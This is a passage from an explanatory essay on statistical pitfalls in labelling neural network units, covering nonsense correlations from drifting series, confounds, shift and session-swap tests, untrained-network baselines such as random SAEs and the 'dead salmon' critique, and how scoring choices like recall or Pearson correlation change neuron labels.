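The figure of 0.55 is only a rough guide. It assumes both series are first-order autoregressive and stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour does not change over time. The formula also matches the spread of chance correlations but may be wrong about the shape of the distribution far from zero, where the largest of 36,864 scores lies. Small errors in $a$ and $b$ matter a great deal when both are near 1. If each is 0.999, the 5,000 steps are worth about five independent ones. Afyouni and colleagues add that the existing corrections fail when the two series really are correlated, and they propose a more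 general one that allows for this.

Only the product $ab$ enters the formula, so the correction disappears if either series has no autocorrelation. A random walk is the other extreme, since it adds a new random step to its last value and never returns to a fixed mean. If both series are random walks, both autocorrelations are effectively 1, and a longer record doesn't help. According to *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2025), the correlation between two independent random walks has the same distribution however long they run. By contrast, *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) explains that the correlation between independent autoregressive series settles around zero as the record gets longer.

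Udny Yule described the problem in 1926 and called such results nonsense correlations. One of his examples was the correlation between death rates and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. Using a different measure of correlation does not avoid the problem. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) addresses rank correlations, and *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) addresses distance correlation, which also detects curved relationships. The second paper cites a simulation in which 1,000 pairs of independent 500-step walks produced substantial distance correlations.

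### Drift in recordings from brains

Neurons' firing rates also drift, and physiologists have compared them with something the animal cannot know. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, used public recordings of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice, whose heads were held still while they watched images. Meijer counted each neuron's spikes in one-minute bins and correlated the counts with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum in the same minutes.

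At the usual 5% significance level, 70.5% of the neurons correlated with Bitcoin and 68.8% with Ethereum, with some correlations above 0.85. Meijer then applied the Bonferroni correction, the strictest common way to allow for a large search, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. After this correction, 34.7% of the neurons still correlated with Bitcoin and 33.9% with Ethereum. When he replaced the prices with random numbers that had no autocorrelation, only 4.9% of the neurons passed at the 5% level, consistent with the effective-sample-size formula.

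A reviewer objected that neuroscientists almost never use one-minute bins, according to the published reviews in Martinez Vergara's *Can a mouse understand the crypto market?* (2021). The final paper therefore includes a second analysis, with 500 windows of 300 milliseconds placed at random times. About 60% of the neurons still correlated with each currency, and about 24% did so after the Bonferroni correction. Meijer also filtered the prices to find out which fluctuations produced the correlations. Removing trends slower than 0.3 cycles per hour greatly reduced the number of significantly correlated neurons, while removing faster fluctuations slightly increased it. This is good evidence that slow drift was the main cause. The percentages deserve less weight, because each mouse had about 690 neurons on average, and all the neurons in one recording were compared with the same stretch of prices.

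Nobody believes that mice follow Bitcoin, so the error is easy to see. It is much harder to see when the variable is one that the animal might plausibly track. Many studies had reported neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, that represent action values. An action value is the reward that an animal expects from a particular action, such as turning left. A common model updates the value $Q$ of the chosen action after each trial,

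$$
Q(t+1)=Q(t)+\alpha\,\bigl(R(t)-Q(t)\bigr),
$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\alpha$ the learning rate. With a low learning rate, $Q$ changes slowly, just like a drifting neuron. Researchers looked for neurons whose firing correlated significantly with the value of exactly one of two actions, and reported that 10 to 40% of striatal neurons qualified.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, ran this test on simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk. The test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, when slightly less than 10% should have passed by chance. Of the simulated neurons that did encode an action value, also only 42% passed, because random variation in their firing kept many from passing. The share of neurons that pass the test is therefore very weak evidence of how many encode an action value.

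Recordings from real neurons gave similar results. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared them with action values from a simulated experiment that no animal had experienced, and found matches for 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Longer experiments did not solve the problem, because the correlation needed for significance falls as the number of trials rises. For random walks, the share of false matches is higher in longer experiments.

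They then compared each neuron with action values from its own session and with those from other sessions. In an earlier study of rats, the standard analysis had marked 32% of neurons as action-value neurons, and the comparison across sessions reduced this to 3.6%. The stricter test misses some real cases, recognising 29% of the simulated action-value neurons instead of 42%, but that loss is far too small to explain the fall.

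Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with a new analysis of their own recordings from rats and monkeys. They agreed that the usual tests produce too many false matches, but in several areas of the rat brain, including parts of the striatum, more neurons passed even the comparison across sessions than chance would predict. They also argued that this comparison can be too strict. The better side switched after about 40 trials in every session of their experiments, so the action values from one session tended to resemble, or mirror, those from another. A real action-value neuron would therefore also match the wrong sessions quite well.

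The reply makes it likely that some neurons do track action values. It doesn't show that the original percentages were right, and the two sides mostly analysed different recordings. The points they agree on are reason enough to doubt any "snow cell" or "position neuron" whose only support is a standard significance test on a slowly changing series.

### Shared causes

A confound is a different problem from drift. A unit that follows the time of year will correlate with snow depth every winter. The two are not independent, so testing for chance should not rule out the correlation, and more data will only confirm it. Yet the unit may carry no information about snow beyond what a calendar would provide.

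The usual remedy is partial correlation, which measures how closely the unit $u$ and the snow depth $z$ correlate once a straight-line effect of the season $s$ has been taken out of both:

$$
r_{uz\cdot s}=\frac{r_{uz}-r_{us}\,r_{zs}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{us}^2)(1-r_{zs}^2)}}.
$$

Suppose the unit correlates with the season at 0.9, snow correlates with the season at 0.8, and the unit correlates with snow at 0.72. Since $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, the partial correlation between the unit and snow, controlling for the season, is zero, so the season accounts for all of the correlation between them.

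Controlling for a confound works only if the researcher has chosen the right one and measured it well. Suppose the unit and the snow each correlate at 0.9 with the true progress of winter, and at 0.81 with each other for that reason alone. The researcher has only the calendar date, which correlates with the true progress of winter at 0.8 and therefore with the unit and the snow at 0.72. After controlling for the date, the partial correlation between the unit and the snow is 0.61, which looks like strong evidence of a link when there isn't one. A curved relationship causes a similar problem. Snow depth is zero all summer and then builds up, so controlling for a smooth yearly wave leaves much of the seasonal pattern in place.

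A researcher can also control for too much. Past precipitation and temperature largely determine how much snow lies on the ground. If the researcher removes their effects thoroughly, hardly any variation in snow will remain, and even a perfect snow unit could have a partial correlation near zero.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, explains that testing a partial correlation between drifting series is much harder than testing an ordinary correlation. Swapping sessions no longer works, because the confound remains related to both of the other series even when they have no direct link. Harris developed an approximate test for this case, but it requires recordings from several sessions.

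Finally, the lack of a significant correlation with a rival variable does not rule that variable out, because the data may be too noisy to reveal the correlation. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that never computes action values and only adjusts its probability of choosing each action. Neurons that followed this probability should have correlated with both action values, in opposite directions. In 38% of them, only one correlation was significant, so the standard test labelled them action-value neurons. Similarly, a unit that correlates significantly with snow but not with temperature could still be a temperature unit.

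### What the remedies catch and miss

When time steps are independent, the simplest way to correct for selecting the best unit is to choose it on one half of the data and score it on the other. An unrelated unit then scores about zero. With slow drift, the two halves may not be independent. Harris simulated ten neurons over 200 trials, with firing rates that shifted slowly at random times, and tried to predict an unrelated variable that drifted in the same way. When he held out random trials, the neurons appeared to predict the variable in all 1,000 simulations, because every held-out trial had close neighbours in the training data. Holding out continuous blocks of trials still produced false successes in 92% of simulations, and training on the past and testing on the future produced them in 61%. Training on the past did work for a variable that switched abruptly between two states, with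 false successes in only 1% of simulations.

False-discovery control limits the expected share of false matches among the units that a search declares significant. It is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, but both rely on correct p-values for the individual units. With 50 effective samples, a chance correlation of 0.3 lies an unremarkable two standard deviations or so from zero. A test that assumes 5,000 independent samples places the same correlation at 22 standard deviations, and no correction for the number of units will remove it. In the Bitcoin study, false-discovery control worked well once Meijer had computed the p-values with tests that allow for drift, leaving at most 0.07% of the neurons significant.

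A researcher can also estimate chance scores from altered copies of the data. Shuffling the time steps is easiest, but it destroys the autocorrelation, so the shuffled series produce scores that are too low. When Meijer shuffled the prices, 41.5% of neurons still passed. If enstrophy changes slowly from step to step, the threshold that Rosenfeld and Sonnewald got from shuffled data for Walrus is probably too low for the same reason.

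Phase randomisation breaks a series down into sine waves, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again, which preserves the autocorrelation. But the end of the new series always joins up smoothly with its beginning, unlike in a drifting series, and the method produced many false matches in Harris's simulations. When Shin and colleagues tested it, they found a false-match rate of only about 5%, which is the correct rate. The results probably differ because Shin and colleagues' simulated neurons followed an autoregressive model, which is close to the method's assumptions, whereas Harris's made occasional lasting shifts. A test that performs well on one kind of drift may therefore fail on another.

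**Time shifts.** If a unit really follows snow, it should match the snow at the time better than the snow of some weeks earlier or later. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, turn this idea into an exact procedure. They cut $r$ steps from each end of one series and slide the other past it, from $r$ steps early to $r$ steps late. They then count the number of positions, $B$, at which the correlation is at least as high as in the original position (which counts as one of them), and compute

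$$
u=\frac{B}{r+1}.
$$

If $u$ is 0.05 or less, the match is significant at the 5% level. With $r=19$, this requires the match at the original position to be stronger than at all 38 others. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) had already described an equivalent test. Yuan and Shou prove that the rate of false matches stays within the limit as long as one of the two series is stationary. A version of the test reduced the share of significant neurons in Meijer's analysis to 4.2%. It is important not to wrap the series round by moving values pushed off one end to the other. Wrapping creates an artificial jump, and Harris found that it led to many more false matches.

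The test loses much of its power if the unit responds to snow after a delay, because the best match then occurs at a nonzero shift. Using the same data to pick the delay that gives the best match would invalidate the test. Yuan and Shou recommend choosing the delay beforehand, or testing several delays and correcting for the number tested.

The smallest possible value of $u$ is $1/(r+1)$, which is also a problem for large searches. A Bonferroni correction for 36,864 units would require $r$ to be at least 737,279, far more than 5,000 steps allow. Because the test works with any measure of association, the researcher can instead repeat the whole search at every shift and check whether the best score at zero shift beats the best scores at the other shifts. This accounts for both selection and drift, but not for the season, because a purely seasonal unit also matches snow best when the two series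 line up.

The session-swapping comparison that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used requires several recordings made under the same conditions, and Harris recommends at least five. Meijer had no other sessions with the same price history, so he compared each neuron's activity with 1,000 stretches of prices from other times, and 5.6% of neurons passed this test.

For a river network, each year could serve as a session. A unit that follows only the average season would fail the test, because it would match last year's snow about as well as this year's. To pass, it would have to follow what was different about this year's winter. The test therefore guards against correlations that come only from the seasonal cycle, which the time-shift test does not, though it may be too strict if most winters are alike. But a unit that follows temperature might also pass, because cold and mild winters usually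 differ in both temperature and snow. Harris warns of a similar problem in animal experiments. If recording quality and the animal's performance both decline from one session to the next, they will correlate across sessions for that reason alone.

**Randomised inputs.** Harris obtained the most reliable results when the experimenter had generated one of the two series at random. The test then compares the real series with many others generated by the same rule. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of an experiment in which images appear mostly on the left for about 100 trials, then mostly on the right. If the electrode loses a neuron after the first 100 trials, the neuron will seem to prefer the left. Comparing the neuron's activity with many other random sequences of left and right blocks shows that such matches are common.

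Physiologists can't randomise how fast an animal chooses to run, but researchers studying a neural network that models a river can feed it artificial weather in which heavy snow years, cold years and early winters occur independently. This separates the possible causes and also accounts for drift. The main risk is that the weather differs so much from the training data that the units behave differently than they would on a real river. Even if a unit passes this test, its correlation may come from the inputs rather than from anything the network learned, since units in an untrained network also respond to the weather.

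## What untrained networks show as controls

Some units in an untrained network will correlate with snow depth even though the network's weights are random. Running the same search on an untrained network gives a baseline for how much correlation to expect from the inputs and architecture alone. In several well-known cases, this baseline is surprisingly high.

### Why random units correlate

Once its weights are fixed, a unit is a fixed function of its inputs, whether or not training chose the weights. Take a unit that adds up five weather inputs with random weights $w_1,\dots,w_5$, and assume that the inputs are independent and vary equally. The unit's correlation with the first input, say temperature, is

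$$
\rho=\frac{w_1}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2+w_4^2+w_5^2}} .
$$

If all the weights come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the median absolute value of this correlation is 0.35. The best of ten such units typically reaches 0.78, and the best of 36,864 reaches 0.996. By comparison, the largest chance correlation among 36,864 unrelated units was only about 0.06 with 5,000 independent time steps. A longer record would have brought that chance correlation closer to zero, but it would not change $\rho$, because the formula does not include the number of time steps. The correlation will also appear in held-out data, and no test for chance should remove it.

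Snow depth is harder to match than temperature because it depends on months of past weather. But an untrained recurrent network keeps some trace of recent inputs, and a unit that happens to be more active in cold weather will tend to correlate with snow every winter.

### Place, border and number units

Physiologists have found place cells in and around the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation, along with neurons that fire when an animal is close to a wall (border cells) or facing a particular way (head-direction cells). Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for similar units in networks built to recognise objects in photographs, a task with no obvious need for them. A simulated agent moved around a square area in a virtual laboratory, and the networks received its view in 24 directions from each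 of 289 positions.

Many units in the trained networks met the usual criteria for one of the three cell types, and often for more than one. Untrained networks contained such units too. Linear probes trained on the views from 30% of the positions could also locate the agent at new positions much better than guessing, whether or not the network had been trained.

Luo and colleagues then ranked the units by how well they fitted each cell type, left out the highest-ranked ones and trained new probes on the rest. This made little difference to how well the probes decoded position, and leaving out the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Leaving out the units with the largest weights in the original probes impaired decoding more, but some was still possible. This is good evidence that position can be decoded from these networks without the place-like units. It doesn't show whether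 the networks themselves depend on those units, because the units were removed only from the probes' input and none of the networks had to navigate.

One of the paper's reviewers made much the same objection, and added that to cast doubt on place cells, Luo and colleagues would have to show that real recordings look no better than the control. There are reasons to expect that they do look better. Most of the tuned units in the networks depended on the direction of view, whereas many place cells do not. Also, when a landmark moves, the preferred directions of the brain's head-direction cells turn together, even in cells for directions facing away from the landmark. Separate responses to visual features would not explain this. Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null hypothesis and not a model of the brain. That is a reasonable aim, but a null hypothesis counts against place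 cells only to the extent that it reproduces the measurements, and they had not yet checked whether theirs does.

The dispute over number-selective units is more about statistics. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) showed images of 1 to 30 items to a network trained only to recognise objects. They counted a unit as number-selective if its response differed significantly with the number of items but not with the style of the image, such as dots of random size or dots with a constant total area. With 336 images, 3,601 of the 37,632 units (9.6%) in the final convolutional layer met this criterion. The tuning curves of these units closely resembled those of neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex.

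Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, found units tuned to particular numbers of dots even after randomly shuffling the weights of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Adding two simple inputs can produce such tuning. For example, one input might rise from 0 to 5 to 6 as the number of dots goes from 1 to 10 to 30, while another falls from 6 to 5 to 0. A unit that adds them gives 6, 10 and 6, so it responds most to 10 dots even though neither input does.

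Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated Nasr and colleagues' test on an untrained network with random weights and found that 12.8% of the units were number-selective, a larger share than in the trained network. They attributed this to the small number of images. When they used 20 images instead of 7 for each combination of number and style, the share in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 images it fell to zero. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly.

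Small samples probably let these units pass, because the test requires that style make no significant difference and a small sample can easily fail to reveal a real one. Chance matches to number are unlikely to explain the result. The test used a 1% significance level, so only about 1% of units should have passed if none had responded to anything that varied with number. Most of the units probably did respond to something that varied with number, but the larger samples showed that they also responded to size, density or shape. When Zhang and Wu trained a network specifically to tell the numbers apart, about 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per combination, so the test can detect a consistent response to number, at least on images like those used in training.

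Trained and untrained networks can also have similar shares of selective units but differ in how those units respond. According to *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, the preferred numbers in an untrained network were skewed towards the extremes, and the units' average responses were more variable than after training. For other categories, the shares differ too. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes face-selective units in an AlexNet with random weights, but *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports substantially fewer category-selective units in a random AlexNet than in trained ones. Training can therefore still have an effect when an untrained network already contains some face units.

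### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

SAE features often have clearer descriptions than single units, which might make them seem safer. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on several randomised versions. In one version, they redrew all the weights at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, and randomised the layers in between. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no feature could consistently correspond to a word.

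They then scored 100 features from each SAE automatically. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages had activated the feature. The score was the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. In many settings the features of random and trained models had similar scores, while those of the noise control stayed close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew.

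The descriptions of random features need not be wrong. Suppose a token's embedding is $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $z$ lists a large number of properties, few of which are present at once, $D$ turns them into a vector and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. A random layer that multiplies the embedding by a matrix $W$ gives

$$
Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon .
$$

A random linear layer preserves the properties $z$ but represents them along new directions, so an SAE may still find them. Real layers are not linear, but in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random nonlinear layers also seemed to preserve this structure or even strengthen it. The researchers left open which effect matters more in language models.

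The trained and random models did differ in how many kinds of token activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy

$$
H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v,
$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$. The entropy is zero if the feature responds to one token only. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, whereas features in the randomised models stayed closer to single tokens. So training did change the features, but the average interpretability score largely missed the change.

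### The dead salmon and a better test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such results point to a general weakness in the field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis explains a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

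It collects examples from several kinds of method:

- saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the output;
- probes and SAEs;
- circuit discovery, which looks for a small subnetwork that carries out a task;
- causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm.

The last two rely on interventions, so intervening is not a complete safeguard either.

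The analogy with the salmon is imperfect. A correction for multiple comparisons removes the salmon's emotions. It would also remove the simplest example in the paper, a set of weak correlations between the sentiment of film reviews and the activations of a randomised BERT. But it wouldn't remove the place-like units or the SAE features in random networks, which really do respond to their inputs. For these harder cases, the paper proposes a comparison with many randomised networks instead of with chance. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the result for the trained network, such as the highest correlation in a search, and $T^{(1)},\dots,T^{(B)}$ the results of the same analysis on $B$ randomised networks. The p-value is

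$$
\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.
$$

Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, provided that none of them matches the trained one.

This comparison can change the conclusion considerably. When the researchers trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 randomised copies. This can happen because a review's words already reveal much of its sentiment, and random layers can pass on the differences between words.

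They also tested the claim that language models represent space, using Gurnee and Tegmark's list of world places and the Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Here they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers kept it significantly higher. Much of the geography that a probe finds in this small model is therefore already in the embeddings. Training also produced the embeddings, so the comparison measures what the later layers add, not how much geography the whole model learned.

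The broader proposal in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed and how to measure error. The best explanation $e$ is then the one with the lowest expected error,

$$
L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D(q(\mathfrak C),S_e(q))\bigr],
$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen range $\mu$, $q(\mathfrak C)$ the network's true answer, $S_e(q)$ the answer that the explanation gives and $D$ the difference between them. The estimate should come with its uncertainty and with tests against stated alternatives, of which a random network is only one.

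A correlation search fits this scheme. The question is how deep the snow is at each time step, the allowed explanations are single units, and the error can be $1-r^2$, the share of the variance a unit leaves unexplained. If several units have almost the same error, the researcher should report all of them, as with the overlapping soil-water cells in the river networks. Exploratory work is exempt because its purpose is to find hypotheses, not test them.

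### Learned and used

If an untrained network's units correlate with the variable as strongly as the trained network's do, the claim that the network learned the variable is weaker, but the trained network may or may not use it. For example, a network that predicts river flow might start with a unit that is active in cold, wet weather. Training could leave the unit mostly unchanged but increase its weight in the flow calculation. The unit's correlation with snow would stay about the same, but the trained network would depend on the unit.

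Networks can make use of random structure. Heap and colleagues cite Zhong and Andreas (2024), who trained only the embeddings of some transformers and left all the other weights random. The models still acquired surprising algorithmic abilities, which must have relied on the random layers.

A unit may correlate with the variable more strongly than units in an untrained network do and still have no effect on the output. Only an experiment on the trained network, such as ablation, can rule this out.

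### Reporting the difference

A report should first specify the control, because different controls answer different questions:

| Control | What it preserves | What a higher score in the original network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | Architecture and inputs | Training raised the score in some way |
| Shuffled trained weights | Also the sizes of the trained weights | The arrangement of the weights matters |
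| Trained embeddings, random layers | What the embeddings contain | The trained layers add something |
| Partly trained network | Whatever it learned up to that point | Later training raised the score |
| Randomly rotated activations of one layer | Everything a linear probe can read | The variable lines up with single units |

The researcher should repeat the search on every control network, with the same inputs, delays and score, and pick the best unit in each one. A researcher who compared the best trained unit with an average untrained one would mistake the effect of selection for an effect of training. If the claim is that a particular unit learned to follow snow, that unit's correlation before training also matters.

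The best scores from the trained and untrained networks both belong in the report, along with the spread of the untrained scores. Suppose the best cell in a trained river network correlates with snow at 0.85, the median of the best cells in 100 untrained networks is 0.78, and two of the 100 reach 0.85 or more. The p-value is 3/101, or about 0.03. The difference in correlation is only 0.07, but the variance left unexplained falls from 39% to 28%. A reader given only the 0.85 would credit training with far too much, and the p-value alone doesn't measure how much training contributed.

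Training can also raise the correlation for reasons unrelated to snow. A trained river network may well have memory cells that change more slowly than a random network's, because it has to store information about months of weather, and slowly changing series have larger chance correlations with each other. The researcher can check for this by comparing both networks' cells with snow records from the wrong years. If the trained network's advantage is just as large there, its slower cells or the seasonal cycle could explain the result.

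Comparing one trained network with 100 random ones supports a conclusion only about the trained network. To claim that learning to predict river flow generally produces snow cells, a researcher would have to train several networks from different random starting weights and report how many beat the control.

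## How the choice of score and inputs changes the label

A unit can be mislabeled even if its correlation with a variable holds in new data, is stronger than in every untrained control, and recurs each time the network is retrained. A unit labeled a "snow cell" may actually respond to cold, or to snow only under certain conditions. The label that appears to fit best depends on the score used to compare the candidates and on the inputs the network received.

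### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* fits the methods of 19 earlier studies into a single framework. A researcher runs the network on $n$ inputs and lists the unit's activations, $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. A second list, $c=(c_1,\dots,c_n)$, records whether the concept named by the label is present in each input, as a 1 or a 0 or as a probability. The score is a function $s(a,c)$. Studies differ in the function they use, the source of $c$ (labelled data, human raters or another model), the inputs, and whether each entry in the lists covers a whole input or only a pixel or token.

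Take six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active only for the first three. The right label is "pet". Recall is the share of the active inputs that contain the concept, and precision is the share of the inputs containing the concept that activate the unit. Together with intersection over union (IoU), they give:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
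|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, the overly broad label "animal" scores as well on recall as "pet" does, and the overly narrow label "dog" scores as well on precision. The problem with recall matters a great deal in practice, because perhaps the most common way to check a label is to see whether it fits the unit's most activating inputs, which measures only recall.

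The paper turns the example into two tests, both of which start from a correct label. The missing-labels test deletes each positive entry of $c$ with probability one half, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive entries at random until there are about twice as many, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. The researchers tried 18 scores on real units from image and language models, and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. For real units, the percentages were:

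| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity (correlation without subtracting the means) | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC (precision and recall combined over all thresholds) | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| $F_1$ | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
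| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| AUC, with activation predicting the concept | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| AUC, with the concept predicting activation | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fail |

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on one input in 1,000 and matches its label perfectly. If half of the positive labels disappear, accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree, only falls to 99.95%, because both are absent from nearly all inputs. Pearson's correlation drops from 1 to 0.71, and it would drop by the same amount if the number of positive labels doubled instead.

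Even Pearson's correlation fails if researchers compute it on the wrong inputs. To save effort, some studies use a sample in which half the inputs are among those that activate the unit most strongly and half are random. With such a sample, the correlation fell for only 60.3% of real units in the extra-labels test. This may explain why the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, did poorly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). The paper examined the 0.6% of neurons whose labels GPT-4 had rated best using this kind of sample. Only 64% of the strings that fitted a label activated the neuron, and only half of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the label.

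The researchers who ran the two tests separately compared the scores on units whose concept they already knew, such as output units trained to recognise one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Pearson's correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.09 for Spearman's correlation. The tests used concepts that are either present or absent, so almost all entries of $c$ were tied at zero. Enstrophy varies continuously, so Spearman's correlation could still be a reasonable choice for the enstrophy search in Walrus.

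Passing the tests is, in the paper's words, a "necessary (not sufficient)" condition for a reliable score. The wrong labels in the tests are subsets or supersets of the right one, so the tests don't cover confusing "snow" with "cold", which is neither. If the data has snow on every cold day and on no other day, the two labels produce identical lists, and every score will rate them equally. A good score also can't supply a label that nobody has proposed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, distinguish labels that miss a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending, from labels that miss a shared context, such as topic or tone. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observational scores do not in general determine what would happen if someone changed the unit.

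### Bumps and narrow ranges

Pearson's correlation has another weakness when the target is continuous, like snow depth or position. It measures how well a straight line fits the relationship, but many units respond nonlinearly.

A unit could have an activation of 0, 0.2, 1, 0.2 and 0 when an agent is at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 centimetres along a one-metre track. If the agent spends equal time at each point, the unit's correlation and rank correlation with position are both exactly zero, because the rise in the first half cancels the fall in the second. Yet anyone who knows the activation can work out exactly how far the agent is from the middle, though not on which side.

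Moving the peak to 25 centimetres changes the activations to 0.2, 1, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the correlation to −0.53. With the peak at the start of the track, the correlation is −0.80. The same kind of response can therefore look unrelated to position, moderately related or strongly related, depending on where it peaks. The features that count characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku also peak at different places, so ranking them by correlation would favour those that peak at the lowest and highest counts.

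A narrow range can hide a relationship that is perfectly straight. Suppose a unit's activation equals the target variable plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the target's standard deviation is $\sigma$, the correlation is

$$
r=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}} .
$$

The correlation is 0.71 when $\sigma$ is 1 and 0.24 when $\sigma$ is 0.25. The unit responds in the same way in both cases, and regressing its activation on the target would give a slope of 1 in both. A researcher who tests the unit on a series of similar winters could easily dismiss it because of the low correlation.

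The range of the inputs can also change the label. Suppose a unit adds snow and cold with equal weights, plus the same noise, and that snow and cold vary independently. In a basin where snow has a standard deviation of 1 and cold has one of 0.25, the unit correlates with snow at 0.70 and with cold at 0.17. If the standard deviations are swapped, the correlations are swapped too. Two researchers studying this unit in different basins could therefore disagree, one reporting a snow cell and the other a cold cell, and each would be able to replicate the result in their own basin.

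Plotting the data prevents many of these mistakes. A scatter plot of activation against the target shows a bump. It also shows whether a high correlation comes from a few extreme days or from two clusters, such as summer and winter, with no relationship within either cluster.

With thousands of points, a binned response curve is easier to read. The researcher divides the target's range into intervals and plots the unit's average activation in each, much as a physiologist draws a tuning curve. The curve should include the spread within each bin and the number of observations, since a bin with hardly any data reveals little about the response there. The correlation ratio measures the share of the activation's variance that lies between bins:

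$$
\eta^2=\frac{\sum_b n_b(\bar a_b-\bar a)^2}{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2},
$$

where bin $b$ has $n_b$ observations and an average activation of $\bar a_b$. For the unit with its peak in the middle of the track, $\eta^2$ is 1 although $r$ is 0. But bins also fit noise. With $k$ bins and $n$ independent observations, an unrelated unit has an average $\eta^2$ of $(k-1)/(n-1)$. Ten bins and an effective sample size of 50 would give about 0.18 by chance.

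Mutual information, which also detects the bump, is

$$
I(A;Z)=\sum_{a,z}p(a,z)\log_2\frac{p(a,z)}{p(a)\,p(z)} .
$$

Specifying one of five equally likely positions takes 2.32 bits. The unit's activation provides 1.52 of them, whether it peaks at 50 or at 25 centimetres. With the peak at 50, the other 0.80 bits are missing because, at four of the five positions, the activation doesn't distinguish left from right.

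Mutual information also has drawbacks. Small samples inflate it, and it doesn't show whether the unit's response rises, falls or peaks. A narrow range still lowers the score. For the noisy unit, with normally distributed values, it drops from 0.5 bits when $\sigma$ is 1 to 0.04 bits when $\sigma$ is 0.25. Mutual information can find units that a straight line would miss, but describing them still requires a response curve.

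### The same unit on different text

Data sets differ in much more than the range of one variable. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, passages from a Wikipedia-based question-answering data set, a separate sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For units in the final layer, they read the ten sentences from each source that produced the highest activations.

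On Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they were historical statements that began with a date. In the novels, they included descriptions of people taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Each list alone would have suggested a clear label.

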